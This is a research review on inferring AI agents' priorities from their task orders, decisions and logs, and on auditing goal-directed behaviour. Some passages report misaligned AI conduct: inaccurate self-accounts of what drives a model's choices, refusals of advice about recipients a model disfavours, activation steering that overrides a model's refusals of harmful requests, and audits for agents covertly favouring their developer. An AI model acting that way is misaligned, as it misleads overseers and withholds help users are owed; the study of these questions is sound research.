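### Medical decisions with separate beliefs

Yamin and colleagues gave models cases from four medical domains: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each case, the model diagnosed the patient as ill or not ill, or deferred the decision. To allow for differences in belief, the researchers separately asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. They then fitted a logit model to find the weights against a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the AI model's decisions, given its stated probabilities.

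Suppose the fitted losses are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. If the model assigns a patient a 30% chance of being ill, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and diagnosing no illness has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Deferring has a loss of 0.5, so the model should defer. At a 60% chance, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of 0.4, so the model should diagnose illness.

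The consistency score is the percentage of cases in which the model's decision had the lowest cost by this calculation. Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what costs they would use, both for the whole domain and for particular cases, and calculated the score using their answers.

| Model | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs it reported for the domain | Costs it reported for each case |
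|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The fitted weights did better than the self-reports for every model, although for Llama the margin over its case-by-case reports was under one point. All the models' self-reports tended to exaggerate how much more heavily they weighted a missed illness than a false alarm.

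The comparison gives the fitted costs an advantage, because the researchers chose them to match the models' decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some domains. A deferral cost near zero is enough to match such a model, so the match is little evidence of how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

The results are not very sensitive to errors in the stated probabilities. When the researchers added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10%, the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5%.

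### Predicting the effect of an instruction

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use, and tested whether the fitted costs could predict how much this would reduce the total cost of the models' decisions. For each prediction, they replaced the model's fitted costs with the requested ones, kept its stated beliefs, and worked out the decisions it should then make. The correlation between the predicted and actual reductions was 0.56, so the predictions accounted for about 31% of the variation.

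These predictions use only the model's behaviour before the instruction, so an analyst could have made them in advance. They assume the model adopts the requested costs exactly, which often didn't happen. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the requested ratio, Llama to overshoot it, and DeepSeek to move in the wrong direction.

The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers re-estimated the costs from the decisions the models made after the instruction. The analyst has to see those decisions first, so this is not a forecast. It does show that a change in costs, with beliefs held fixed, describes the instruction's effect well.

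Even the 0.56 would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the result of a simpler forecast. A model whose original decisions scored very poorly by the requested standard had more room to improve, so a forecast based only on those original scores might have done nearly as well.

The method failed when the researchers supplied accurate probabilities instead of costs. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, the original fitted costs should have predicted the improvement, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It was 0.75 when the researchers re-estimated the costs afterwards. The models deferred less after the change, as if being given an explicit probability had raised their cost of deferring.

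Researchers can try to control for an agent's beliefs by stating the facts in the prompt, such as the chance that a bug will leak data. This is complicated because mentioning explicit risks might also change how the agent weighs its other tasks.

### Models' own accounts of their choices

Models' reports about medical costs were poor, but other experiments suggest that models can partly identify what drives their choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, and neither option was better on all four. The model picked an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

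Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on another 100. Across four model families, with and without extended reasoning, the regressions correctly predicted 80.4% of the new choices. Predicting that a model would choose whichever option was better on more attributes was considerably less accurate, so weighting the attributes differently improved the predictions.

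The attribute that contributed most to the fitted prediction matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance, because at most three attributes can favour the chosen option, and a random guess among those would be right at least a third of the time. However, many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes had similar contributions. The mismatch rate was 42.0% in those cases, but only 11.0% when one attribute was clearly ahead.

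The most informative test used 314 cases in which the fitted and stated attributes differed. Removing the fitted attribute from the description changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the stated one, so the fitted weights were a better guide to what caused the choice. An analyst could run the same test on a to-do list. If an agent says it ordered its tasks by deadline but the fitted weights point to duration, the analyst can remove each attribute in turn and see which removal changes the order more.

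These experiments have no independent record of the model's true preference weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such a record by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate 100 characters with randomly generated preferences. In one example, the model chose flats on behalf of Macbeth, who might care a lot about ceiling height and dislike natural light. The training data included the characters' choices but not their preference weights.

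Weights estimated from the trained models' new choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had used to generate the training data. Fitted preferences are rarely checked against a known answer in this way. Imperfect training or imperfect estimation could explain why the correlations weren't higher. The models' reports of their own weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the estimates. The original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, gave reports that were almost unrelated to them, so the trained models weren't just guessing what most people would want.

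After further training on accurate reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Developers may be able to train agents to explain their priorities more accurately, but for now an agent's explanation of its task order is a hypothesis that needs testing.

### Carrying weights into a new setting

Preferences measured in one setting may not apply in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied three games in which a player's own interests conflict with the group's. In one, players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also measured the same preferences with 15 established tests, most of them from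 behavioural economics.

The preferences from the standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played the games, but models of behaviour fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. This may be because the tests usually isolate one concern at a time, while the games require trading off several. Working through a to-do list also requires such trade-offs, so an analyst who wants to predict the order in which an agent will do its tasks should probably start with its orders on other lists rather than its answers to a questionnaire.

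Besides preferences, Abels and colleagues' model of each player includes a tendency to repeat the last action, occasional choices that ignore the payoffs, and sometimes planning only one step ahead. Without these terms, the fitted preferences could reflect habit or poor planning.

Inferred priorities can also predict an agent's choices well when those choices actually depend on something else, such as the order in which the options are listed. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) fitted a choice model to an AI agent's preferences between ways of running a hospital emergency department. It compared the model's predictions with those of a benchmark that used only the order in which the options appeared. This comparison is even more important for task orders, because an agent that always works down the list is perfectly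 predictable even if it has no priorities.

### Advice, refusals and effort

A model might work harder for something it favours. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with five unnamed frontier models. They measured each model's preferences among 72 possible donation recipients by asking about every pair. In separate conversations, they tested whether those preferences affected the model's advice, refusals and accuracy.

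When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' advice produced rankings that had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with their own preferences. But asking a model which recipient it prefers is nearly the same as asking it which one to donate to. The refusals are more interesting, because nobody had asked the models to treat the recipients differently. All five models refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

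The effects on performance were tiny and inconsistent. The models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage after being told that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In one of the two models with a positive effect, accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 89.5%.

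Slama and colleagues found no effect when the models worked as agents on general assistant tasks and cybersecurity challenges. They acknowledge that these tests could have missed small effects. On the cybersecurity challenges, each model made 400 attempts for its favourite recipients and 400 for its least favourite, far too few to detect a difference of half a percentage point. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so a model that deliberated about who would benefit might behave differently.

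Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for the same effect in writing, where quality can vary more. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. Values fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's text won. Each model did the same task for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one from the bottom third. Other language models, which were not shown the outcomes, judged which text was better.

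The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in value didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

An instruction stressing the need to do well, by contrast, produced the better text 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Zhou and Ackerman argue that this shows the models had room to improve and the judges could recognise better work. The argument is good but not conclusive, because the instruction also made the texts longer, by an average of 66 words for the incident reports, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. The models may have treated the instruction as a request for a fuller answer.

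The models responded to some consequences, so they weren't ignoring the imaginary sponsor. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause. But their responses to ordinary consequences did not follow their own ranking of them.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* seems to support the opposite conclusion. In that study, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose and carry out in a separate session. They also correlated with how well the model did the tasks, as judged by a language model, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41.

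The difference probably arises because Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks. For example, counting from one to a billion gets a low rating, and no model can do it properly. Task category alone explained 68% of the variation in ratings, so differences between tasks could produce much of the link between motivation and performance. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only what was at stake.

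So if an agent leaves a task until last, the task's low priority weight is not by itself a reason to expect poor work. Neither Zhou and Ackerman nor Slama and colleagues settle whether priorities between tasks predict the quality of the work, because they measured preferences about the work's outcomes, not about the work itself. A useful experiment would have models do the same task both when they had chosen it and when they had rejected it, then compare the quality.

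### Preferences inside the model

A fitted weight would be more convincing if something inside the model corresponded to it. Gilg and colleagues also tested this with the probe they built to compare personas. They trained it on the model's internal activity while the model read a single task with no alternative present. On unseen tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the fitted values at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

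The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 for topics left out of the probe's training data, and a similar probe trained on another model's representation of the text did worse. These results suggest that the probe did more than recognise topics the model likes, such as mathematics. When the researchers added instructions such as "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks rose roughly in line with the model's choices.

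Gilg and colleagues also changed Gemma's choices by altering this activity, a technique called steering. When Gemma had no persona, steering moved its chance of choosing a task from about 1% to about 99%, while steering in a random direction had no effect. The same methods produced no comparable change in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better, so an internal signal can predict choices very well without giving researchers a way to control them.

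The signal may also represent something broader than a preference between tasks. The same probe gave different scores to true and false statements, and steering along it could override Gemma's refusals of harmful requests. The signal might be closer to a general sense of what is right or acceptable for the character the model is playing. Other directions in the model's activity also predicted its preferences, and Gilg and colleagues don't claim to have found the only such signal.

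In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion words, using stories the model had written about characters feeling each emotion. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities. The more an activity's description activated the "blissful" pattern, the more the model tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74.

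Adding the "blissful" pattern to an activity's description raised its score by an average of 212 Elo points, which would raise an even chance of being chosen to 77%. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points, which would cut an even chance to 15%. Across 35 emotions, the patterns that best predicted the model's preferences also changed them the most. However, these were only stated preferences, and the model didn't have to do the activities it chose.

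Internal measurements could help show whether an agent did a task first because it liked the task or because it wanted to get it over with. If a probe trained on forced choices gave high scores to the tasks the agent did first, liking would be the better explanation. Low scores would suggest that the agent disliked those tasks and wanted to finish them early.

### Tests on task order

Few studies have tested whether priorities inferred from an agent's task order predict its other behaviour. In *The Default Trap*, Li and colleagues showed that a stated plan or a reversed list changes what an agent looks up first, but they measured these effects directly and did not predict them from fitted weights. Newsham and Prince checked whether each persona's task order matched what psychologists would expect, which is a loose test of prediction. The contextual ranking model predicted new rankings, but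 the rankings came mostly from people.

*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) goes further by putting its inferences to practical use. It treats repeated runs of an agent as noisy versions of a single workflow and infers which steps have to come before others. It then turns the result into a program that carries out the workflow with less repeated reasoning by the language model, and that could fail if a dependency were missed. But the method recovers precedence constraints, not priorities. It treats the rest of the order as incidental, though that part might reflect what the agent favours.

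Nobody seems to have fitted priority weights to an agent's task orders and then used them to predict its effort or its response to a new instruction. Both tests would be easy to run. Suppose a rank-ordered logit gives duration a coefficient of −0.5 per hour, and the agent has four otherwise equal tasks that each take one hour. One is writing an email, and the analyst now tells the agent that it will take three hours. This should multiply the email's weight by exp(−1), or 0.37, and lower the chance that the agent starts with it from 25% to 11%. If the agent still starts with the email in a quarter of new runs, the coefficient fits the earlier task orders but doesn't predict how the agent responds to a change in duration.

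Testing whether inferred priorities predict effort would take more care, because an agent's work may get worse as its record fills up, whatever the task. The analyst would have to assign the tasks in random order and then check whether the agent did better work on the ones it had put first when it was free to choose.

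## Evidence from the logs of working agents and people

A company that runs agents every day collects far more records of task order than any experiment could, at almost no extra cost. But nobody shuffled the task lists in those logs, chose at random which tasks would appear together, or checked that the agent could do them in any order. An analyst has to reconstruct which tasks the agent could have done at each step, and errors in that reconstruction can look exactly like preferences.

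An agent's task order may reflect the user's instructions rather than the agent's own priorities. Suppose an agent has no preference between reports and emails, but starts with whatever the user calls urgent and otherwise chooses at random. If users call the report urgent in 60% of runs, the email in 10% and neither in the rest, the report comes first in 75% of runs, and a ranking model would give it three times the email's weight. Adding a term for urgency to the model fixes this if the log contains the user's words, but not if the user explained the deadline in an earlier conversation that the log omits.

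Interruptions make the order of tasks ambiguous. An agent may pause a report to answer an email, starting the report first but finishing the email first. If the email arrived halfway through the report, the agent did not choose the report over the email when it started. Parallel work causes another problem, because a log has to list simultaneous tasks in some sequence. For scientific computing logs, *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* sorts tasks by start time and breaks ties by task name. An analyst who did the same with an agent's parallel tasks could mistake alphabetical order for the agent's priorities.

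Task lists also differ systematically between runs. If users tend to send small bugs along with reports and large bugs along with emails, "fix a bug" means something different in each comparison. Keeping only successful runs adds another bias. If answering the email early often makes the job fail, the email will come late in the remaining runs even if the agent often tried it early.

### A dependency that looks like a priority

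Unknown dependencies may be the most damaging gap, because they affect every run in the same direction. Suppose again that the agent has the usual four tasks and cannot answer the email until the report is done, but that it has no preferences and picks at random from the tasks it can do.

The agent starts with the report, the bug or the files, each in a third of runs, and never with the email. The email comes last in 61% of runs, and the report never does. An analyst who doesn't know that the email depends on the report and fits a Plackett–Luce model to many runs gets weights of about 1.4 for the report, 1 for the bug, 1 for the files and 0.3 for the email. The agent then seems to favour the report over the email by 4.6 to 1, and more data would make the analyst more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

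Removing the email from the list of options until the report is done solves the problem, and the four weights come out equal. The analyst therefore needs to know which tasks were possible at each step, but logs often don't record this.

### Partial orders and the frontier

*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* tries to recover the dependencies from the action sequences alone. It represents the dependencies as a partial order, a set of "must come before" relations that may leave some pairs of actions unordered. No action can come before itself, and if A must come before B and B before C, then A must come before C. In the four-task example, the only relation is that the report must come before the email.

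The frontier is the set of remaining actions whose prerequisites are all complete. At the start it contains the report, the bug and the files, and the email joins it once the report is done. The method assumes that the agent nearly always chooses from the frontier, with these probabilities:

P(next action is a) = (1 − ε) × (1 + S(a))^β / [sum of (1 + S(b))^β over every b in the frontier] + ε / (number of remaining actions)

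Here S(a) is the number of remaining actions that depend on a, directly or through other actions. The first term is zero if a is outside the frontier. The small number ε allows for errors in the log, and β controls how strongly the agent favours actions that unlock more work. This is a Plackett–Luce model restricted to the frontier, with weights that come from the dependencies.

With β set to 1, the report has a weight of 2 because the email depends on it, while the bug and the files have weights of 1. If ε is ignored, the agent starts with the report in half of its runs. The formula has no term for how much the agent values the report. The researchers call the formula "a tractable inductive bias, not a literal model of agent policy", and they don't assume that agents count the tasks an action would unlock.

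The method searches through many possible partial orders and estimates the probability of each relation from the log to find the dependencies. Suppose β is close to 0 and we compare two candidates, one with no constraints and one in which the report precedes the email. Without constraints, every order of the four tasks has a probability of 1/24. With the constraint, each permitted order has a probability of at least 1/18, because the agent has fewer options. Ten runs with the report before the email therefore favour the constraint by a factor of at least about 18. But if ε is 0.01, a single choice of the email before the report counts against the constraint by a factor of 100.

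### Why both orders have to appear

If the report precedes the email in every run, the agent may have had no choice about the order, or it may have a strong habit or preference. The log looks the same in each case. Two actions can count as unordered only if the log contains successful runs in both orders.

A strong preference can look like a constraint. If an agent favours the report over the bug by 20 to 1, there is a 61% chance that it will do the report first in all ten runs. The frontier formula has no term for such a preference, so the method would tend to classify it as a dependency.

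To avoid learning one model's habits, the researchers recommend collecting runs from several language models at a temperature above 0.7, and stopping when new runs no longer reveal pairs in a new order. This helps if the models have different habits, but a habit they share will still look like a constraint.

If the models have the same tools and permissions, it seems sensible for an analyst studying priorities to pool their runs to find the frontier, then fit weights to each model's own choices within it. If one model fixes the bug before doing the report and succeeds, the report isn't a prerequisite for the fix, so another model that always does the report first has some other reason.

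### How much the method recovers

The researchers tested the method on two scientific workflows and on six cloud-computing jobs, such as setting up a network and then launching servers in it. Cloud architects wrote down the true dependencies for the six jobs, and agents built on models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi produced 54 successful runs. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and fall when a method misses real dependencies or reports false ones. Heuristics Miner is an established program for extracting workflows from business logs.

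| Workflow | Actions | Unordered pairs seen both ways | Frontier method | Heuristics Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRASearch | 22 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Epigenomics | 41 | 95% | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Six cloud jobs | 5–12 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

A simpler baseline infers a dependency whenever one action comes before another in more than half of the runs, which treats every preference as a constraint. It scored only 0.11 on Epigenomics. Inductive Miner, another baseline, allowed every recorded run, but only by permitting almost any order. A more exact Bayesian method would have needed over 1,000 hours for the smaller scientific workflow because it has to count all the orders that each candidate allows.

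These scores depend heavily on how varied the runs are. On the cloud jobs, the frontier method's score fell from 0.95 to 0.57 when only 60% of the unordered pairs appeared in both orders. The real agents' runs were mostly less varied. All the unordered pairs appeared in both orders in the simplest job, but only 12.5% to 53% did in the other five. To reach full coverage, the researchers added artificial runs sampled at random from the architects' own dependencies.

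The headline scores therefore show that the method works when the runs are varied enough, but not that 54 ordinary agent runs were enough. The artificial runs also came from a sampler with no priorities, so they are a weak test of whether the method can tell a dependency from a strong preference.

On Epigenomics, the method added 20 false dependencies and missed 4 real ones. That balance suits someone automating the workflow, because a false dependency only slows the work, while a missing one can crash it. Both errors are a problem for inferring priorities, because a missing dependency creates a false preference, as with the email, and a false dependency hides a real choice. An analyst could fit the weights under many plausible partial orders and check whether the conclusions hold.

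Unlike a preference, a suspected dependency can also be tested directly by trying the actions in the opposite order. When the researchers turned the inferred dependencies into programs that ran without further reasoning, four of the six cloud jobs succeeded. In one failure, the program tried to set permissions on a security group that didn't exist yet.

### Comparing agents by what they would do

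Logs from different agents also raise the question of whether weights fitted to one agent apply to another. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, compared 100 open-weight models using 500 recorded runs of a text game about household chores, rather than running each model on the game. At each of the 10,388 steps, they gave every model the history so far and measured the probability it assigned to the next recorded action. Two models are close on the map if they assign high probability to the same actions and low probability to the same actions, after an adjustment for each model's overall confidence.

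To check the map, the researchers ran eight models and measured how much their behaviour diverged. The map's distances put the 28 pairs of models in nearly the same order as the measurements did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but overestimated the divergence by a median factor of 7.5. The researchers conclude that the map shows which models are similar, but not how much they differ.

Models close together on the map also acted alike on new chores. A model's action sequences were closer to those of its five nearest neighbours than to those of the remaining models, by 0.88 standard deviations of edit distance. The gap was 0.40 for the five models closest in size and 0.65 for the five closest in success rate. The map's advantage over success rate largely disappeared in the other three environments. Each model did each task only once, so some of the differences between sequences may be due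 to chance.

Such distances can help an analyst decide whether to pool two agents' logs, or notice that an agent changed after an update. They can't show which tasks either agent favours, for the same reason that the distance from a to-do list can't. Two agents may also act alike because the job has one efficient route and both are good enough to find it.

The scoring technique could reveal more about priorities than the distances do. At any point in a log, the analyst could obtain an open model's probability for each remaining task, then swap two tasks in the list and measure the probabilities again. This would allow small experiments on old logs, but only with models that provide these probabilities.

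Fujikawa and colleagues also varied the harness, the program that manages an agent's history, planning and reasoning. Changing it moved the same language model to a different place on the map. An analyst who finds that an agent's priorities changed should therefore check whether its harness changed at the same time.

### Radiologists who left the queue

People's work logs are a useful check on these interpretations, because researchers know much more about what people are trying to do than about what agents are trying to do. In *Discretionary Task Ordering* (2018), Ibanez, Clark and colleagues studied 2.4 million radiological diagnoses. Each doctor was assigned a queue of scans in a prescribed order but could read them in a different order.

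The doctors tended to skip ahead to scans they expected to finish quickly and to scans similar to the one they had just read. They left the queue order more often as they gained experience, and when the queue was longer or more varied. Someone reading the logs could mistake the habit of choosing quick or similar tasks for a priority, whether the logs came from doctors or an agent.

Leaving the queue slowed experienced doctors down. Ibanez and colleagues report in their online appendix that it added about 8% to 9% to a scan's reading time in most versions of the analysis, and about 5% in a version that adjusted for differences between hospitals. Jumping to the shortest scan added roughly another 4%. The slowdown shrank with experience. Much of it probably came from the time spent looking through the queue for a better scan.

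Doctors who leave the queue may differ from those who don't, so simply comparing their reading times could mislead. But the hospitals' system assigned scans to queues at random, so chance determined whether a queue contained a short or similar scan. This affected whether the doctor left the queue, but there was no obvious reason for it to affect how long the chosen scan took. The researchers used this random variation to estimate the effect of leaving the queue.

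The random assignment also showed that doctors worked faster when similar scans happened to arrive together, but more slowly when they grouped the scans themselves. A log of only the finished sequence would contain the same batches in both cases. An analyst studying an agent likewise needs both the original list and the completed order to tell whether the agent grouped similar tasks itself or they happened to arrive together.

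These doctors were probably trying to finish quickly but misjudged how much time choosing would take. Someone who inferred their goals by assuming that they planned well would have to conclude that they weren't trying to finish quickly.

### Easier patients under pressure

Priorities can also change with workload. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) examined over 90,000 visits to a hospital emergency department across two years. Doctors chose their next patient from a shared waiting list, and the researchers could reconstruct who was waiting at each moment. About 18% of patients were "easy", meaning a nurse had judged their condition less serious.

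Each additional patient already in a doctor's care raised the odds that the doctor would pick an easy patient next by 18%. Doctors had 4.3 patients on average. A doctor with seven patients would have about 1.6 times the odds of a doctor with four. The 2020 version of *Task Selection and Workload*, which covers six years of data, also found that doctors chose easier tasks when their workload was higher.

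As these doctors got busier, they may have chosen easier patients because they didn't have enough attention left for another complicated case, or because they wanted to shorten the waiting list. Both explanations are better than concluding that they cared more about mildly ill patients when they were busy, which would follow if people always chose what matters most to them first. Choosing easy patients sped up work in the short term, but doctors with a stronger tendency to do it were less productive in the long run.

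The researchers also ran laboratory experiments, and they attribute the tendency to the good feeling people get from finishing something. This explanation needs independent replication. Journals have retracted several other papers by Francesca Gino, one of the researchers, over concerns about their data. Many Co-Authors, a project that documents who collected the data for Gino's joint papers, includes this one.

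An agent could show a similar pattern without having feelings. It has the most tasks left at the start, so if a long list makes it favour quick tasks, it will do several of them early and then seem to change its priorities as the list shrinks. A rank-ordered logit can represent this with a term that multiplies a task's ease by the number of tasks remaining. Comparing lists of different lengths then helps to separate the effect of workload from the effect of time spent working.

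Incentives can also affect the order without appearing in the log. *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads*, in Radiology Business, describes a study of radiologists who picked scans from a common pool, with data from more than 2.1 million exams, 62 hospitals and 115 radiologists. The radiologists appeared to choose better-paid scans over more urgent ones. An analyst who didn't know the payment rates might have concluded that they found certain scans more interesting. Similarly, an agent's training may have rewarded some kinds of work more than others, and its logs won't show that.

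### Learning an expert's scheduling rule

The motive matters less when the aim is only to predict the next task. In *Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2016) learned scheduling rules from demonstrations by comparing the task the expert chose with each task the expert passed over. They didn't compare the passed-over tasks with each other, because the expert hadn't yet chosen between them.

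For each comparison, the program takes the difference between the two tasks' features, such as their deadlines and the worker's travel distance. It adds features of the whole situation so the rule can change with the circumstances. A classifier then learns to predict which of two tasks the expert would do first, and the task that wins the most comparisons becomes the next candidate. A second classifier determines whether to start that task now or wait, an option that ordinary ranking models leave out.

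One of the features records whether a task's prerequisites are complete, so the program can learn that experts never pick a blocked task, instead of treating blocked tasks as unpopular. The researchers could include this feature only because they already knew the dependencies.

The first test used an artificial expert that switched between three rules, depending on whether travel, shared equipment or deadlines were the main bottleneck. The best classifier chose the right task in 95% of the cases where the expert acted, and waited in 96% of the cases where the expert waited. But the expert waited 96% of the time, so in 1,000 moments the classifier would start about 38 tasks correctly and about 38 when it should have waited. Accuracy figures for logs with a lot of idle time need to be converted into counts like these.

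The second test used a game in which people deployed decoys to protect a ship from missiles. The program learned from 15 successful games at a time and then played a scenario it hadn't seen. It beat the average human score in 12 of 16 scenarios, with a mean of 87,540 points against 74,728 for the human players. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because it learned only from games in which the player stopped every missile, while the human average included games that went badly.

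### Using accidental variation

One successful run in an ordinary log where the agent completed the email before the report proves that the report wasn't a prerequisite for the email in that run. A large log can show that an agent's order is predictable, or that it changed on a particular date. An analyst who has a record of the list, the user's request and the tasks available at each step can adjust for each task's position in the list, stated urgency and known dependencies.

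Adjustment can't remove influences the log doesn't record, such as the agent's beliefs about how long tasks take, rewards from its training, or a deadline the user mentioned elsewhere.

The best remedy within a log is to look for variation unrelated to the tasks, like the random queues in the radiology study. A company may already distribute jobs at random between identical agents, or a database may return a customer's records in an arbitrary order, which works like deliberately shuffling the list. An outage can also help. When the email server is down for an hour, the analyst can see what the agent does while it can't send the email, and whether it returns to the email as soon as the server recovers or leaves it until the end.

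## Using task order in audits of goal-directed behaviour

In an audit, someone tests an agent for a particular kind of unwanted behaviour. The auditor can choose the task lists, instructions and time limits, so they don't have to wait for an event such as an email server failure.

An audit needs a more specific question than "Does this agent have goals of its own?", which is too vague to test. If the worry is that an agent favours its developer, task order could help show whether it does tasks that benefit the developer earlier than other tasks when the instructions, durations, deadlines and dependencies give it no reason to. The auditor has to decide beforehand which tasks count, because tasks can be grouped in so many ways that some group will nearly always seem to come early. The auditor also has to decide beforehand which kinds of list and system instructions the answer should cover,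 and how large an effect would matter.

An audit of task order looks for an unstated goal, such as favouring the agent's developer. Recent measures of goal-directedness mostly concern stated goals, and skill at pursuing those is a separate property. An agent could do excellent work on whatever the user asks and favour nobody, or it could be careless about everything and still start with its developer's tasks.

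### Effort towards a stated goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it by comparing an agent's average score with two others:

goal-directedness = (actual score − score from random actions) / (score with full use of its abilities − score from random actions)

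A goal-directedness of 1 means the agent does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. In one task, a model has up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If a model measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only job, its towers might average 17 cm. If they actually average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

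Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all since superseded, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Some models built a planned tower equally well in both settings, and the researchers wonder whether models become less impatient towards the end of a job. If so, an agent might take less care over the tasks it does first.

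A low score could mean that another goal is competing with the stated one. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measuring. But they don't measure such goals, and carelessness would produce the same score. A perfect score doesn't rule out an unstated goal either, if the agent can pursue that goal without doing worse on its tasks. For example, an agent can do its developer's tasks first and still do every task as well as it can.

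### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring an unstated attraction in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They ran one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, ten times on each of 300 mazes. The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time to reach a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

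Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of the model's moves were wrong, so the key's effect was weak, but 75% of those wrong moves went towards it. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs.

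An audit of task order can copy the design of the two-route maze. The stated goal gives no reason to prefer either route, so a consistent preference must have another source. The right baseline is how often the model takes the same route when the key is absent, which need not be 50%. Even a clear effect of the key wouldn't show that the model has a goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games.

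They also argue that behaviour alone is not enough, because an agent with a mistaken view of the maze can look as if it doesn't care about the goal. To check this, they trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed maze had been accurate.

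This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map of the maze, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. In an open maze, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even a random move would often fit the reconstructed map. The true maze also explained the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed map did, at about 87% against 82.5%. An auditor could apply the same idea to a task list by checking whether an agent that starts with its developer's task also expects that task to be quick.

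### Trade-offs between two stated goals

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, used litmus tests to measure how 16 models balance conflicting goals. In one test, a model manages four workers for 30 rounds, assigning one of four tasks to each worker in every round. Larger tasks pay more, and the most productive worker earns the company 19 times as much per unit of work as the least productive. The model has to maximise revenue and minimise differences in pay, but nobody tells it how to weigh the two. Equalising pay costs about 30% of the highest possible revenue. The litmus score runs from 0, for a model that equalises pay, to 1, for one that maximises revenue.

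Fish and colleagues report two further scores that help to interpret the litmus score. The competency score measures how well a model does when it has only one of the two goals. The reliability score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the litmus score across 18 runs. All but one model had a competency score of at least 0.90, but four had a reliability score below 0.80. Claude 4.1 Opus was competent, but all its runs had litmus scores either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so its average could suggest a compromise between the goals that did not occur in any run.

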